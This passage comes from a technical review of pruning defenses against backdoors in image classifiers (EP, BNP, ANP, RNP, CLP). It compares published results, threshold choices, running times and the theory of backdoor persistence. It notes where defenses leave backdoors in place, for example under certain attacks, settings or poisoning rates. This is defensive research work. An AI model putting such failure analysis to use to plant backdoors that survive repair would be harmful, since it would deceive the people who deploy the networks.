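| BadNets, one target | 93.86 / 100.00 | 91.67 / 5.40 | 93.46 / 1.38 | 62.99 / 99.89 | 63.05 / 3.93 | 62.94 / 0.61 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 / 93.89 | 90.29 / 86.22 | 93.69 / 1.06 | – | – | – |
| Trojan | 94.06 / 100.00 | 93.44 / 8.11 | 93.54 / 2.06 | 64.09 / 99.99 | 62.68 / 10.43 | 63.86 / 0.77 |
| Label-consistent | 93.14 / 100.00 | 91.13 / 11.76 | 91.89 / 2.84 | 64.94 / 84.74 | 60.98 / 15.69 | 64.71 / 0.41 |
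| Blend | 94.17 / 99.62 | 93.66 / 5.03 | 94.07 / 1.90 | 63.30 / 99.70 | 62.49 / 0.61 | 63.12 / 0.74 |
| Input-aware | 93.87 / 97.91 | 93.52 / 10.61 | 92.78 / 9.88 | 61.40 / 98.28 | 61.39 / 4.67 | 59.09 / 8.70 |
| WaNet | 94.50 / 99.67 | 94.12 / 0.51 | 94.06 / 0.56 | 60.76 / 99.92 | 54.82 / 86.98 | 59.52 / 1.57 |
| SSBA | – | – | – | 66.51 / 99.78 | 60.98 / 1.01 | 63.49 / 0.42 |
| Average | 94.03 / 98.72 | 92.54 / 18.23 | 93.36 / 2.81 | 63.43 / 97.47 | 60.91 / 17.62 | 62.39 / 1.89 |

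CLP lowered the average ASR to 2.81 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1.89 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by 0.67 and 1.04 points, respectively. It was least effective against the input-aware attack on both datasets, leaving an ASR of 9 to 10 percent after pruning.

Most of ANP's higher average comes from a single failure on each dataset. Without the all-to-all attack, ANP averages 6.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and CLP averages 3.1 percent. ANP's all-to-all figures are identical to those in the EP paper, so they are one result published twice rather than a replication.

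The CIFAR-10 results probably contain a copying error. The paper also tested neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes the network to match the attention maps of an already fine-tuned copy. NAD's clean accuracy and ASR are identical to ANP's on single-target BadNets, the input-aware attack and WaNet. ANP's ASRs match their printed average of 18.23 percent, but the average of NAD's is 3.67 percent, not the printed 4.30, which suggests that the wrong numbers are in NAD's column. NAD's summary figures for Tiny-ImageNet are also inconsistent. The printed average ASR is 62.13 percent, but the average of the individual results is 45.57. CLP's averages are correct on both datasets.

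The EP and CLP papers appear to use some of the same CIFAR-10 networks, so their results can be compared directly. The figures before pruning match to two decimal places for both versions of BadNets, for Blend and for the input-aware attack. CLP did about as well as EP and BNP on both versions of BadNets and on Blend, although EP had the poisoned data and BNP had clean images. On the input-aware attack, EP and BNP lowered the ASR to below 1 percent and kept slightly more clean accuracy than CLP.

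Zheng and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, keeping u at 3. The labels for 1 and 10 percent seem to be swapped in their results, since the row marked 1 percent repeats most of the main 10 percent figures and the accompanying text fits the reversed labels. If so, CLP still works at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, leaving an ASR of about 10 percent for the label-consistent attack and below 4 percent for the other four attacks.

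### Later tests

CLP did much worse when Iwahana and colleagues tested it against six attacks, also with 10 percent of the images poisoned. The figures are percentages averaged over the attacks, with clean accuracy first and then ASR.

| Test | No defense | CLP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.73 / 99.71 | 75.73 / 29.33 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.23 / 98.95 | 80.75 / 51.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.16 / 99.82 | 52.56 / 1.84 |
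| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.20 / 99.54 | 50.41 / 9.77 |

One network worsens the averages in the first row. After CLP, the CIFAR-10 network with a WaNet backdoor had a clean accuracy of 10.23 percent and an ASR of 100 percent, which is consistent with it labeling nearly every image "airplane". In the original tests, CLP had removed WaNet from the same type of network while lowering clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Without WaNet, the averages in the first row are 88.8 percent clean accuracy and 15.2 percent ASR, still much worse than the original results. With u at 3, CLP can delete at most a tenth of the channels in each layer, so either u was lower in this test or the WaNet network depended heavily on a few of the deleted channels.

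CLP lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50, a deeper network, by more than 40 points on average. ANP and RNP also reduced accuracy on the same networks, to averages of 33.81 and 57.60 percent. Fine-pruning kept accuracy at 91.39 percent and lowered the ASR to 13.63 percent.

On GTSRB, CLP failed in two opposite ways. The WaNet network's clean accuracy fell to 20.59 percent. For BadNets and Blend, clean accuracy fell by less than two points, but the ASR stayed at 92.98 and 99.41 percent. A few clean images would reveal the first kind of failure, but not the second.

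## How much to prune: clean accuracy against backdoor removal

EP, ANP, RNP and CLP each rank neurons by a suspicion score, and the pruning threshold determines how many the defender deletes. Deleting too few leaves the backdoor working, while deleting too many removes features the network needs for ordinary images.

Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 94 percent and three neurons that carry a backdoor. Any one of the three is enough to make the network classify an image with the white square as "airplane". The defender deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the most suspicious, and stops when the next deletion would bring the total loss of clean accuracy above 5 points. For simplicity, assume that the losses from individual deletions add up.

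If deleting each backdoor neuron lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points, the defender can delete all three, which removes the backdoor and leaves clean accuracy at 93.4 percent. Now suppose that two of the neurons also help to classify ordinary images, and deleting either one lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Deleting one of these and the neuron that doesn't help lowers accuracy by 4.2 points. Deleting the last neuron would bring the loss to 8.2 points, so the defender stops pruning, and the attack still succeeds as often as it did at the start.

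A poor ranking can have the same result. Suppose pruning each of the three backdoor neurons lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points, but ten ordinary neurons that each lower it by 0.5 points rank above the last backdoor neuron. After two backdoor neurons and nine ordinary ones are pruned, the loss is 4.9 points. Pruning stops there, with one backdoor neuron still in place. Clean accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task or the method has ranked the neurons badly.

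### Choosing a threshold without the attack success rate

The defender can measure clean accuracy on trusted images, but measuring the ASR requires the trigger. A limit on accuracy loss therefore controls the damage from pruning without showing whether the backdoor is gone. In the example with three backdoor neurons that contribute little to clean accuracy, the backdoor disappears after a loss of 0.6 points. The defender cannot tell, and may keep deleting useful neurons until the loss reaches 5 points. A limit of 1 point would prevent most of that unnecessary loss, but it would also stop pruning earlier when removing the backdoor neurons greatly reduces clean accuracy.

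Dunnett and colleagues also note that a defender who tunes any defense's settings on validation images can use them only to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Setting those images aside also leaves fewer for the defense itself.

Even clean accuracy is hard to measure precisely with so few images. With 500 images, each one counts for 0.2 percentage points, so pruning a neuron that lowers accuracy by 0.2 points changes the outcome for about one image. If pruning truly lowers accuracy by 5 points, the drop measured on 500 images will usually be between 3 and 7 points. With only 100 images held back for validation, each one counts for a full point.

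Measuring accuracy on images from the training set can also overstate it. Wu and colleagues found that a network with a label-consistent backdoor scored 99 percent on the clean training images they used for fine-tuning. A normally trained network of the same design scored 93.65 percent on test images.

### The settings that control pruning

In EP and CLP, the defender mainly chooses u, the number of standard deviations by which a neuron's score must differ from its layer's average for the neuron to be pruned. ANP and RNP instead use a mask cutoff. In ANP, the number of final masks below the cutoff also depends on the perturbation budget and the coefficient α, which weighs ordinary accuracy against stability under perturbation.

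| Method | Setting | Change that leads to more pruning | Value for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP | u | Lower | 3 |
| CLP | u | Lower | 3 |
| ANP | Mask cutoff | Higher | 0.2 |
| ANP | α | Lower | 0.2 |
| ANP | Perturbation budget | Higher | 0.4 |
| RNP | Mask cutoff | Higher | Several, in steps of 0.05 |

RNP's code tries a series of cutoffs, a form of dynamic thresholding. The defender can compare several versions of the repaired network, but only by clean accuracy.

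A mask cutoff can delete a different share of neurons in each network. Wu and Wang tested mask cutoffs and fixed pruning percentages on four networks with BadNets backdoors. No single percentage suited both ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, because ResNet-18 had a low ASR only after they deleted more than 5 percent of its neurons, while MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of clean accuracy beyond 5 percent. All four networks had high clean accuracy and a low ASR with any mask cutoff between 0.2 and 0.5.

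This result makes the cutoff look more universal than it is. The same cutoff worked for every network only after Wu and Wang gave MobileNet-V2 the smaller perturbation budget it needed.

### Threshold curves

A threshold curve shows how clean accuracy and the ASR change as the defender prunes more. Ideally, the ASR falls to near zero well before clean accuracy starts to drop, leaving a wide range of safe thresholds.

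Zheng and colleagues found this pattern when they lowered u in CLP on ResNet-18. They use the distance between the two drops to measure how easy it is to choose u. For Blend, any value from 3 to 5 gave similar results. The range was narrowest for the label-consistent attack, possibly because its backdoor channels have less extreme scores, but a u of 3 still gave an acceptable result.

Pruning far too much can make the ASR rise again. For some attacks it returned to 100 percent as u approached zero, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to deleting nearly all the channels. Under their formula, a u of zero deletes only the channels with above-average scores, but that is still enough to ruin the network. If a ruined network assigns every image to the attacker's target class, its ASR is 100 percent, whether or not the trigger has any effect.

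The best u also depends on the network's design. In tests with BadNets, the best u was about 9 for VGG-16, but 9 did not work for the other designs. Values between 3 and 4 generally worked across the ResNet, VGG and SENet families. ResNets were more sensitive to the choice of u than the other two.

A u of 9 is a very strict cutoff. By the same limit that applies to EP, at most 1 in 82 of a layer's channels can exceed it. CLP therefore cannot delete any channels from a layer of 64, and can delete at most one from a layer of 128 and six from a layer of 512. For this to work on VGG-16, removing a few extreme channels from the wider layers must have been enough to disable the backdoor. The ResNets probably needed more deletions than this cutoff allows.

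For EP and BNP, the published curves cover BadNets on ResNet-18, with u between 0 and 10. Zheng and colleagues report that a wide range of values keeps clean accuracy high and the ASR very low, and they argue that a defender can use one value of u for every attack on a given dataset. But BadNets is an easy case for EP, which had to delete far more neurons to repair a network attacked with Refool, so these curves do not show that the safe range is wide for other attacks.

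ANP has several settings that affect the trade-off between clean accuracy and backdoor removal. Against BadNets, with a perturbation budget of 0.4 and a mask cutoff of 0.2, Wu and Wang found that the ASR stayed below 4 percent for α up to 0.6, and clean accuracy was at least 90 percent for α of 0.1 or more. With α fixed at 0.2, a budget of 0.2 left an ASR of 7.45 percent, while very large budgets reduced clean accuracy because the masks no longer converged well. They describe budgets from 0.2 to 0.7 as stable.

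The number of training steps also changes the curve. After only 20 steps, deleting the 4 percent of neurons with the lowest masks reduced the ASR to 6.28 percent and clean accuracy to 86.65 percent. The ASR rose again once Wu and Wang had deleted more than 10 percent, which they attribute to backdoor neurons not being fully separated from the rest. With more than 100 steps, the rise disappeared. A defender who stops the optimization too early could therefore raise the ASR by pruning more.

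### Do settings carry over to new attacks?

Since the defender cannot measure the ASR of an unknown backdoor, Wu and Wang suggest tuning on a known one. The defender plants a BadNets backdoor in a network, finds settings that remove it, and applies them to the suspicious network. In their curves for BadNets, Blend and the label-consistent attack, the ASR stayed low until α passed 0.5, so an α of 0.2 chosen on BadNets would also have worked for the other two.

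The method needs a network similar to the suspicious one, with a backdoor the defender understands, and the defender may be unable to train one. A bigger uncertainty is that the unknown attack may respond differently to the same settings. Similar curves for three attacks are encouraging, but a defense that works against one attack can fail against a close variant, as ANP does when BadNets is all-to-all instead of single-target.

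Independent tests in BackdoorBench found that the pruning settings of ANP, CLP and EP had very strong effects on both clean accuracy and the ASR, which conflicts with the original papers' descriptions of these defenses as robust to the choice of settings. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defense, using BadNets and Blend on CIFAR-10 with 5 percent of the images poisoned. Two defenses that retrain the network to forget suspected triggers were much less sensitive. The disagreement may come partly from the range of values tested, since a method can work across a wide range of settings and still fail badly outside it.

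Dunnett and colleagues used default or published settings throughout their benchmark, so their results show what happens when a defender does not tune. CLP's median loss of clean accuracy rose significantly on EfficientNet-B3, while ANP's median ASR rose noticeably on MobileNetV3. The same settings can evidently prune too much from one network and too little from another. CLP's median accuracy loss over all the tests was close to that of fine-pruning, but its losses varied far more, so a defender repairing a single network cannot rely on getting the median result.

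The poisoning rate may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1 to 10 percent and found that the ASR after CLP mostly increased with the rate. They suggest that more neurons carry the backdoor at higher rates, which makes it harder to delete most of them without hurting clean accuracy. CLP's cutoff could also contribute, since it misses extreme channels when a layer has too many of them. The original CLP tests showed the opposite trend for the label-consistent attack, which was hardest to remove at the lowest rate.

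ANP adjusted somewhat to the poisoning rate. Against SIG, it deleted 328 neurons at a 5 percent poisoning rate and 466 at 10 percent. In the 10 percent case, the triggered images no longer formed a single cluster in the network's internal features after pruning. Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning rate had little effect on most defenses, but they tested only 1, 5 and 10 percent.

### One attack, four results

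ANP's published results against BadNets on CIFAR-10 show how much the clean accuracy a method appears to lose depends on the experiment. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested ANP in a comparison of 12 defenses. Its result appears below with those from the papers that introduced ANP, EP and CLP.

| Test | Clean accuracy, before → after | Points lost | ASR after ANP |
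|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 93.73% → 90.20% | 3.53 | 0.45% |
| Zheng and colleagues, EP paper | 93.86% → 93.47% | 0.39 | 3.53% |
| Zheng and colleagues, CLP paper | 93.86% → 91.67% | 2.19 | 5.40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 93.50% → 87.59% | 5.91 | 3.80% |

The ASR was nearly 100 percent before pruning in every test, and ANP reduced it to below 6 percent. However, the loss of clean accuracy was 15 times as large in the worst result as in the best.

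The experiments used different triggers and poisoning rates. Wu and Wang added a checkerboard trigger to 5 percent of the images from other classes. The EP and CLP papers used a poisoning rate of 10 percent, and the EP paper's trigger was a random pattern. All three papers used ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer, across CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. This measurement probably used ResNet-18, since their other measurements on CIFAR-10 did.

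Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole range. Wu and Wang repeated their test five times, and the standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.41 points. The amount of clean data had a much larger effect. With 5,000 clean images instead of 500, they measured 93.01 percent clean accuracy and an ASR of 3.34 percent, close to the EP paper's result with 500.

A different pruning threshold could explain some of the differences. Wu and Wang's result has a lower ASR and lower clean accuracy than the EP paper's, as heavier pruning would normally produce. But the CLP paper's result is worse than the EP paper's on both measures, so the trade-off between them cannot alone explain it. The neuron rankings probably differed too, for example because of different clean images or optimization settings.

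The discrepancy between the EP and CLP papers is especially odd because they share lead authors and report identical figures for the BadNets network before pruning. Their ANP results are identical for the five other CIFAR-10 attacks that both papers cover. For the label-consistent attack, both report 91.13 percent clean accuracy and an 11.76 percent ASR after ANP, but they start from different clean accuracies, 94.99 and 93.14 percent. At least one paper may therefore have reused a result from a different network. ANP lost either 3.86 or 2.01 points of clean accuracy on that attack, depending on which starting figure is correct.

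The average loss in Xu and colleagues' BadNets tests, about 6.5 points, was even higher than the worst in the table.

### Pruning a healthy network

Defenders usually don't know whether a network has a backdoor, so they may prune one that has none. Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy such networks lose under four defenses. One of the four, SEAM, makes the network forget its task and then relearn it from clean images.

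| Defense | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.76% | 96.75% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.78% | 94.38% |
| NAD | 91.89% | 94.81% |
| ANP | 89.23% | 95.97% |
| SEAM | 92.61% | 94.95% |

In one set of experiments on healthy networks, ANP lowered clean accuracy by 4.53 points on CIFAR-10, more than any of the other defenses, but by only 0.78 points on GTSRB, less than any of them. No single figure therefore describes how much accuracy a healthy network loses to ANP.

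The healthy CIFAR-10 network also lost a lot of accuracy compared with the backdoored ones. Across the 14 attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, ANP lowered clean accuracy by an average of 5.3 points, and five of the backdoored networks lost less than the healthy one. Much of the loss may therefore come from deleting ordinary neurons that ANP mistakes for backdoor neurons. One healthy network is too few to estimate how much, but Xu and colleagues tested a larger set of paired networks, and these also lost accuracy without having a working backdoor.

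Losing clean accuracy matters most when backdoors are rare. If a company downloads 100 networks and only one has a backdoor, pruning them all could make 99 healthy networks less accurate. The company could instead run a detector first and prune only the networks it flags. Zhang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small pattern that makes a network assign images to one class. It did not flag the healthy CIFAR-10 network, but it flagged only 7 of the 14 backdoored ones, so pruning only flagged networks would have left half of the backdoors in place.

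### Combining both measures in one score

Some benchmarks combine clean accuracy and the ASR in a single number so that they can rank defenses. Wu and colleagues use the defense effectiveness rate (DER):

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Both drops are expressed as fractions, so a drop of 5 percentage points is 0.05. A perfect defense against a backdoor with an ASR of 100 percent scores 1, and a defense that changes nothing scores 0.5.

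The DER gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. In the four tests of ANP on BadNets, the DER is 0.980 for Wu and Wang, 0.980 for the EP paper, 0.962 for the CLP paper and 0.951 for Zhang and colleagues. The two highest scores are equal to three decimal places, although one network lost nine times as much clean accuracy as the other. A user who cares mainly about accuracy on ordinary images would prefer the network with the smaller loss.

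A useless repair can also raise the score. Suppose a repair damages a CIFAR-10 network with 94 percent clean accuracy and a 100 percent ASR so badly that it labels every image "frog". The ASR falls to zero and clean accuracy to 10 percent, so the DER is (1 − 0.84 + 1) / 2 = 0.58, higher than the 0.5 for leaving the network alone.

Wu and colleagues introduced a second score, the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in the share of triggered images classified correctly. In the frog example, that share rises from zero to about 11 percent, because one in nine of the triggered images shows a frog. The RIR is (0.11 − 0.84 + 1) / 2, or about 0.14, well below the 0.5 for doing nothing.

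Dunnett and colleagues keep the measures separate and divide the loss of clean accuracy by the accuracy before the defense. The division matters on harder datasets, where accuracy starts lower. When ANP lowered the clean accuracy of a Tiny-ImageNet network with a WaNet backdoor from 61.47 to 54.82 percent, the network lost 6.65 points, or 10.8 percent of its original accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network that started at 94 percent and lost the same number of points would lose only 7.1 percent of its original accuracy, but the DER treats the two losses as equal.

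## Running time and data requirements

Besides lowering clean accuracy, a repair takes computing time and can require trusted images. EP, ANP, RNP and CLP are fast compared with training a network, mainly because they process far fewer images, and CLP processes none.

### Counting the operations

A forward pass calculates a network's output for one image. ResNet-18 needs about 560 million multiplications to do this for a CIFAR-10 image. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight affects the loss and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass.

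CLP needs no data or training. It calculates one spectral norm for each of ResNet-18's 4,800 or so channels. In the deepest layers, a filter's weights form a matrix with 512 rows and 9 columns. One way to find the spectral norm is to multiply the transpose of this matrix by the matrix itself, which gives a 9-by-9 matrix, and take the square root of the largest eigenvalue. The multiplication uses each weight nine times, so the network's roughly 11 million weights require about 100 million multiplications, less than a fifth of the number in a forward pass for one image.

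EP and BNP need only forward passes, followed by a simple calculation for each neuron. For 500 images, the forward passes take about 280 billion multiplications. Only the per-neuron calculation grows linearly with the number of neurons, although Zheng and colleagues state that the total computation does for both methods. Doubling the channels in every layer doubles the number of neurons but roughly quadruples the multiplications in the forward passes, because each filter also has twice as many input channels.

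Each step of ANP takes one forward and backward pass to find the harmful perturbation and two more to update the masks, one with the perturbation and one without. Wu and Wang used 2,000 steps, which went through the 500 clean images 500 times. That is about 750,000 forward and backward passes, counting each image separately.

Wu and Wang's timings fit this count. Using ten gradient steps instead of one to find each perturbation raised the running time from 241.5 to 950.1 seconds, or about 79 seconds per added step. Three times 79 is 237, which is nearly all of the 241.5 seconds the one-step version took.

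ANP learns 4,810 masks instead of 11 million weights, but this does not make it faster than fine-tuning, because the gradients still have to pass through the whole network. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps took 93.8 seconds, less than half as long as 2,000 steps of ANP. Wu and Wang found that 100 steps of ANP worked about as well as 2,000 if they pruned less than 8 percent of the neurons, and at the same speed 100 steps would take about 12 seconds.

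A step of RNP's unlearning stage takes about as much compute as a step of fine-tuning, because both change every weight. With 500 images and the default limit of 20 epochs, unlearning takes up to 10,000 forward and backward passes, counting each image separately, and the recovery stage adds more.

Zheng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 150 epochs on about 47,500 images, which takes roughly seven million forward and backward passes. ANP with 2,000 steps needs about a tenth as many, and RNP's unlearning stage needs about one seven-hundredth.

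Defenses that reconstruct the trigger can take almost as long as training. Neural Cleanse searches for a separate pattern for every class. The running time of the method in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) grows with the square of the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, the method took an average of 2,775 seconds, not counting the retraining that follows, while training the network without any defense took 3,060 seconds. With the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the search would take 400 times as long if nothing else changed, or nearly 13 days. The pruning methods do not repeat their work for each class.

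### Published times

The table shows how many seconds each defense took on ResNet-18 with 500 CIFAR-10 images. Zheng and colleagues published these times in the EP and CLP papers.

| Method | Zheng and colleagues | Wu and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| BNP | 0.39 | – |
| CLP, on a CPU | 2.87 | – |
| EP | 10.69 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 12.35 | 93.80 |
| Fine-pruning | 14.59 | 1,427.1 |
| ANP | 22.08 or 25.68 | 241.5 |
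| NAD | 25.68 or 22.08 | – |

The CLP paper reports 22.08 seconds for ANP and 25.68 for NAD, and the EP paper reports the reverse. Both papers report identical times for fine-tuning and fine-pruning, so these are probably the same measurements with the ANP and NAD labels swapped in one paper. The error matters little, since ANP took about twice as long as fine-tuning either way.

Zheng and colleagues describe CLP as "almost five times faster" than fine-tuning, the fastest of the other methods, but their reported running times of 2.87 for CLP and 12.35 for fine-tuning give a ratio of about 4.3. CLP also ran on a CPU (an Intel i7-5930K) while the other methods ran on a GPU (an RTX 2080 Ti), so the ratio doesn't measure the difference in computation.

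CLP does the least arithmetic but took seven times as long as BNP, which presumably ran on the graphics card. CLP averaged 0.6 milliseconds per channel, far more than the arithmetic requires. Most of that time probably went into starting thousands of small calculations one after another.

EP took 27 times as long as BNP, although both use only forward passes. If both processed the same 500 images, the forward passes took very little of EP's time, and estimating each neuron's entropy probably took most of it.

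Wu and Wang's times are much longer, partly because they fine-tuned for 2,000 steps, while Zheng and colleagues made 20 passes through the data, or 80 steps with batches of 128 images. Times for different methods therefore can't be compared across columns.

Both sets of timings are older than RNP. RNP's unlearning stage has the same maximum number of passes as Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning, so it would probably take about 12 seconds at most on their hardware. The recovery stage would add to that.

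*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLP took around 2 seconds, close to the original figure. EP, ANP, RNP and CLP were typically the fastest of the defenses compared. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, a newer method that also reconstructs triggers, were the slowest because they train additional models.

Zhu and colleagues also timed their own defense, BI-BAU, which adjusts the network's weights instead of pruning neurons. On ResNet-18, twenty passes through the data took 418 seconds, compared with 308 seconds for what they call standard training, by which they probably mean standard adversarial training, the method BI-BAU extends. On ViT-B/32, a larger transformer, the times were 947 and 578 seconds. They do not name the hardware, so these figures are most useful for comparing methods within their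 own tests.

### What the times leave out

A defender also has to choose a pruning threshold. This takes little time when the suspicion scores stay the same, because the defender can calculate them once and then try many thresholds. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* recommends pruning until the drop in clean accuracy becomes unacceptable. Steps of 0.05 would require checking about 20 thresholds. Judging by BNP's time, one check on 500 images should take less than 0.4 seconds on Zheng and colleagues' hardware, so all 20 would take less than 8 seconds.

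A pruning search can take much longer when it checks accuracy more often. In Wu and Wang's tests, fine-pruning took 1,333 seconds longer than fine-tuning, although both included 2,000 training steps. Its repeated accuracy checks could explain most of the extra time. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, fine-pruning took only 2.24 seconds longer than fine-tuning, perhaps because they had already chosen how many neurons to prune.

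Changing ANP's perturbation budget or its coefficient α takes even longer, because the defender has to learn the masks again. Trying every combination of five values of each takes 25 runs, or about 1 hour and 40 minutes at 241.5 seconds per run.

Wu and Wang suggest tuning ANP on a known backdoor, which requires additional time to train a network that contains one. They trained their own backdoored networks for 200 passes through the training data, which takes far more computation than running ANP once. EP's 10.69 seconds also exclude the time to train the network on the poisoned dataset, but a defender who wants a network trained on that dataset would have to do this anyway.

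Larger images slow EP, ANP and RNP but not CLP, whose running time depends only on the weights. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger datasets, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same convolutional filters need about 49 times as many multiplications to process it.

### What data each method needs

| Method | Data | Amount for CIFAR-10 | Needs correct labels? |
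|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | None | 0 | No |
| BNP | Clean images | 500, or 10 for some attacks | No |
| EP | Training data that includes triggered images | 500 in the timing test | No |
| ANP | Clean images | 500, also tested with 50 | Yes |
| RNP | Clean images | 500 | Yes |
| Fine-pruning | Clean images | 500 | Yes |

The last column covers only the repair. A defender needs labeled images to check clean accuracy while choosing a threshold with any of these methods, including CLP.

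Wu and Wang tested ANP with different amounts of clean data. Averaged over six attacks, clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points with 50 images, 1.5 points with 500 and 0.5 points with 5,000. Even with 50 images, the ASR was below 6 percent for every attack, whereas fine-pruning with the same images left Blend's ASR at 99.95 percent. Having less data for ANP therefore mainly lowered clean accuracy in these tests, but Chai and Chen later found that ANP could also leave much of the backdoor in place with only ten images.

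More data can slow RNP because its default settings limit the number of passes through the data, not the number of steps. It does not slow ANP if the number of steps and the batch size stay the same.

### When a difference of seconds matters

For a defender repairing one network, the difference between 3 and 25 seconds is unimportant. Collecting the data is likely to take longer. If a person needs five seconds to check each image and its label, 500 images take about 42 minutes. CLP's main practical advantage is therefore that it doesn't need this data. It also doesn't need a graphics card.

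A defender who already has clean images has little reason to choose a method for its speed. The network may be in use for months, and each lost point of clean accuracy means one more error in every hundred ordinary images. A fast method may also leave the backdoor in place. Zhu and colleagues found that the fast pruning methods often struggled when backdoor and ordinary features were closely entangled.

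Running time matters when someone has to process many networks. Suppose the operators of a website want to run a defense on all 100,000 networks it hosts, and each network takes as long as in the published tests. CLP would need about 3.3 days on one processor. ANP, at 241.5 seconds per network, would need about 280 days on one graphics card, and the trigger reconstruction method that took 2,775 seconds would need almost nine years. The operators could divide the work among many machines, but they would still have to pay for the computing time.

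Researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark included 122,236 experiments, so an extra 20 seconds per experiment would have added 28 days of computing.

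## Orthogonality and linearity: what they measure

Pruning works best when the backdoor and the ordinary task use different neurons. Zhang and colleagues proposed two measurements to explain why defenses remove some backdoors and not others. Orthogonality compares the directions in which training on the backdoor and training on the ordinary task move the network's weights. Linearity measures how linearly the part of the network that carries the backdoor behaves. Both measurements require triggered images, so researchers who know the trigger can use them but defenders can't.

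### A backdoor learned first

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and tracked clean accuracy and the ASR. By epoch 10, the ASR of BadNets was already 100 percent, while clean accuracy was 71 percent and rose slowly to 94 percent at epoch 100. Blend and WaNet followed the same pattern.

They therefore describe backdoor learning as a form of continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. The backdoor is the first task and ordinary classification is the second. Networks trained this way often lose the earlier task (catastrophic forgetting), so the framework has to account for the backdoor's survival.

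The two stages overlap more than this description suggests. At epoch 10, clean accuracy was 68 to 82 percent for all the attacks measured, far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The poisoned images also stay in the training data for all 100 epochs and keep reinforcing the backdoor.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated the stages more cleanly by training a network on BadNets data for 10 epochs, then on clean images alone for 100 more. At the end, the ASR was still 100 percent and clean accuracy was 91 percent. This is better evidence that a backdoor can survive later training, although it covers only one attack.

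### Orthogonality

A gradient lists, for each weight in a network, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Orthogonality is the angle between the average gradient on triggered images, b, and the average gradient on clean images, c:

angle = arccos( b · c / (‖b‖ ‖c‖) )

Zhang and colleagues draw separate random batches of clean and triggered images, 1,024 per batch, and run both through the same network. They average the gradients with respect to all the network's weights over each batch, then calculate the angle between the two averages. An angle near 90 degrees means high orthogonality.

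If a network has only two weights, with clean-task gradient c = (1, 0.1) and backdoor gradient b = (0.1, 1), the clean task mainly affects the first weight and the backdoor mainly affects the second. The dot product b · c is 0.2 and each gradient has a squared length of 1.01, so the cosine is 0.198 and the angle is about 79 degrees. If c is (1, 0.5) and b is (0.5, 1), both tasks affect both weights substantially. The cosine is then 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the angle is about 37 degrees.

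The angle also shows what one small step of clean training does to the backdoor. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, derive the effect of a step on a new task on the loss of an old one. For a small step size η, it is approximately

change in backdoor loss = −η · (b · c)

With a step size of 0.1, the backdoor loss falls by 0.02 in the first example and by 0.1 in the second. This loss is measured against the attacker's label, so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Clean training therefore strengthens the backdoor slightly in both cases, and more so when the angle is small. It has no effect at 90 degrees and weakens the backdoor only above 90 degrees. A small angle indicates that the two tasks require similar changes to the weights, not conflicting ones.

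### Why an orthogonal backdoor persists

The first theorem in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* concerns a linearized network, whose output changes in a straight line as its weights change. Write f(x, θ) for the output on image x with weights θ. Let θ₁ be the weights after the backdoor stage and θ₂ the weights after the clean stage. Then

f(x, θ₂) = f(x, θ₁) + ∇f(x, θ₁) · (θ₂ − θ₁)

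where ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. The theorem assumes that for every triggered image, this gradient is at a right angle to θ₂ − θ₁, the total movement of the weights during clean training. The last term is then zero, so

f(x, θ₂) = f(x, θ₁) for every triggered image x

Clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged if it moves the weights in a direction orthogonal to the gradient of the backdoor's output. For example, if the gradient is (0, 2) and the weights move by (3, 0), the output changes by 0 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 0. If the weights move by (3, 0.1), the output changes by 0.2.

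Exact orthogonality is a strong assumption. An algorithm called orthogonal gradient descent enforces it by removing the part of each update that would disturb earlier tasks, but ordinary training has no such rule. The second theorem therefore allows some interference:

R₂ ≤ 2R₁ + 2D

R₁ and R₂ are the average squared errors relative to the attacker's label on triggered images, before and after clean training. D is the average squared change that clean training makes to the outputs on those images. The bound follows from the inequality (p + q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q². If R₁ is 0.01 and D is 0.02, R₂ can be at most 0.06.

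A further result connects D to the gradients:

D ≤ ‖(CᵀC)⁻¹‖² · ‖r‖² · ‖CᵀB‖² / n

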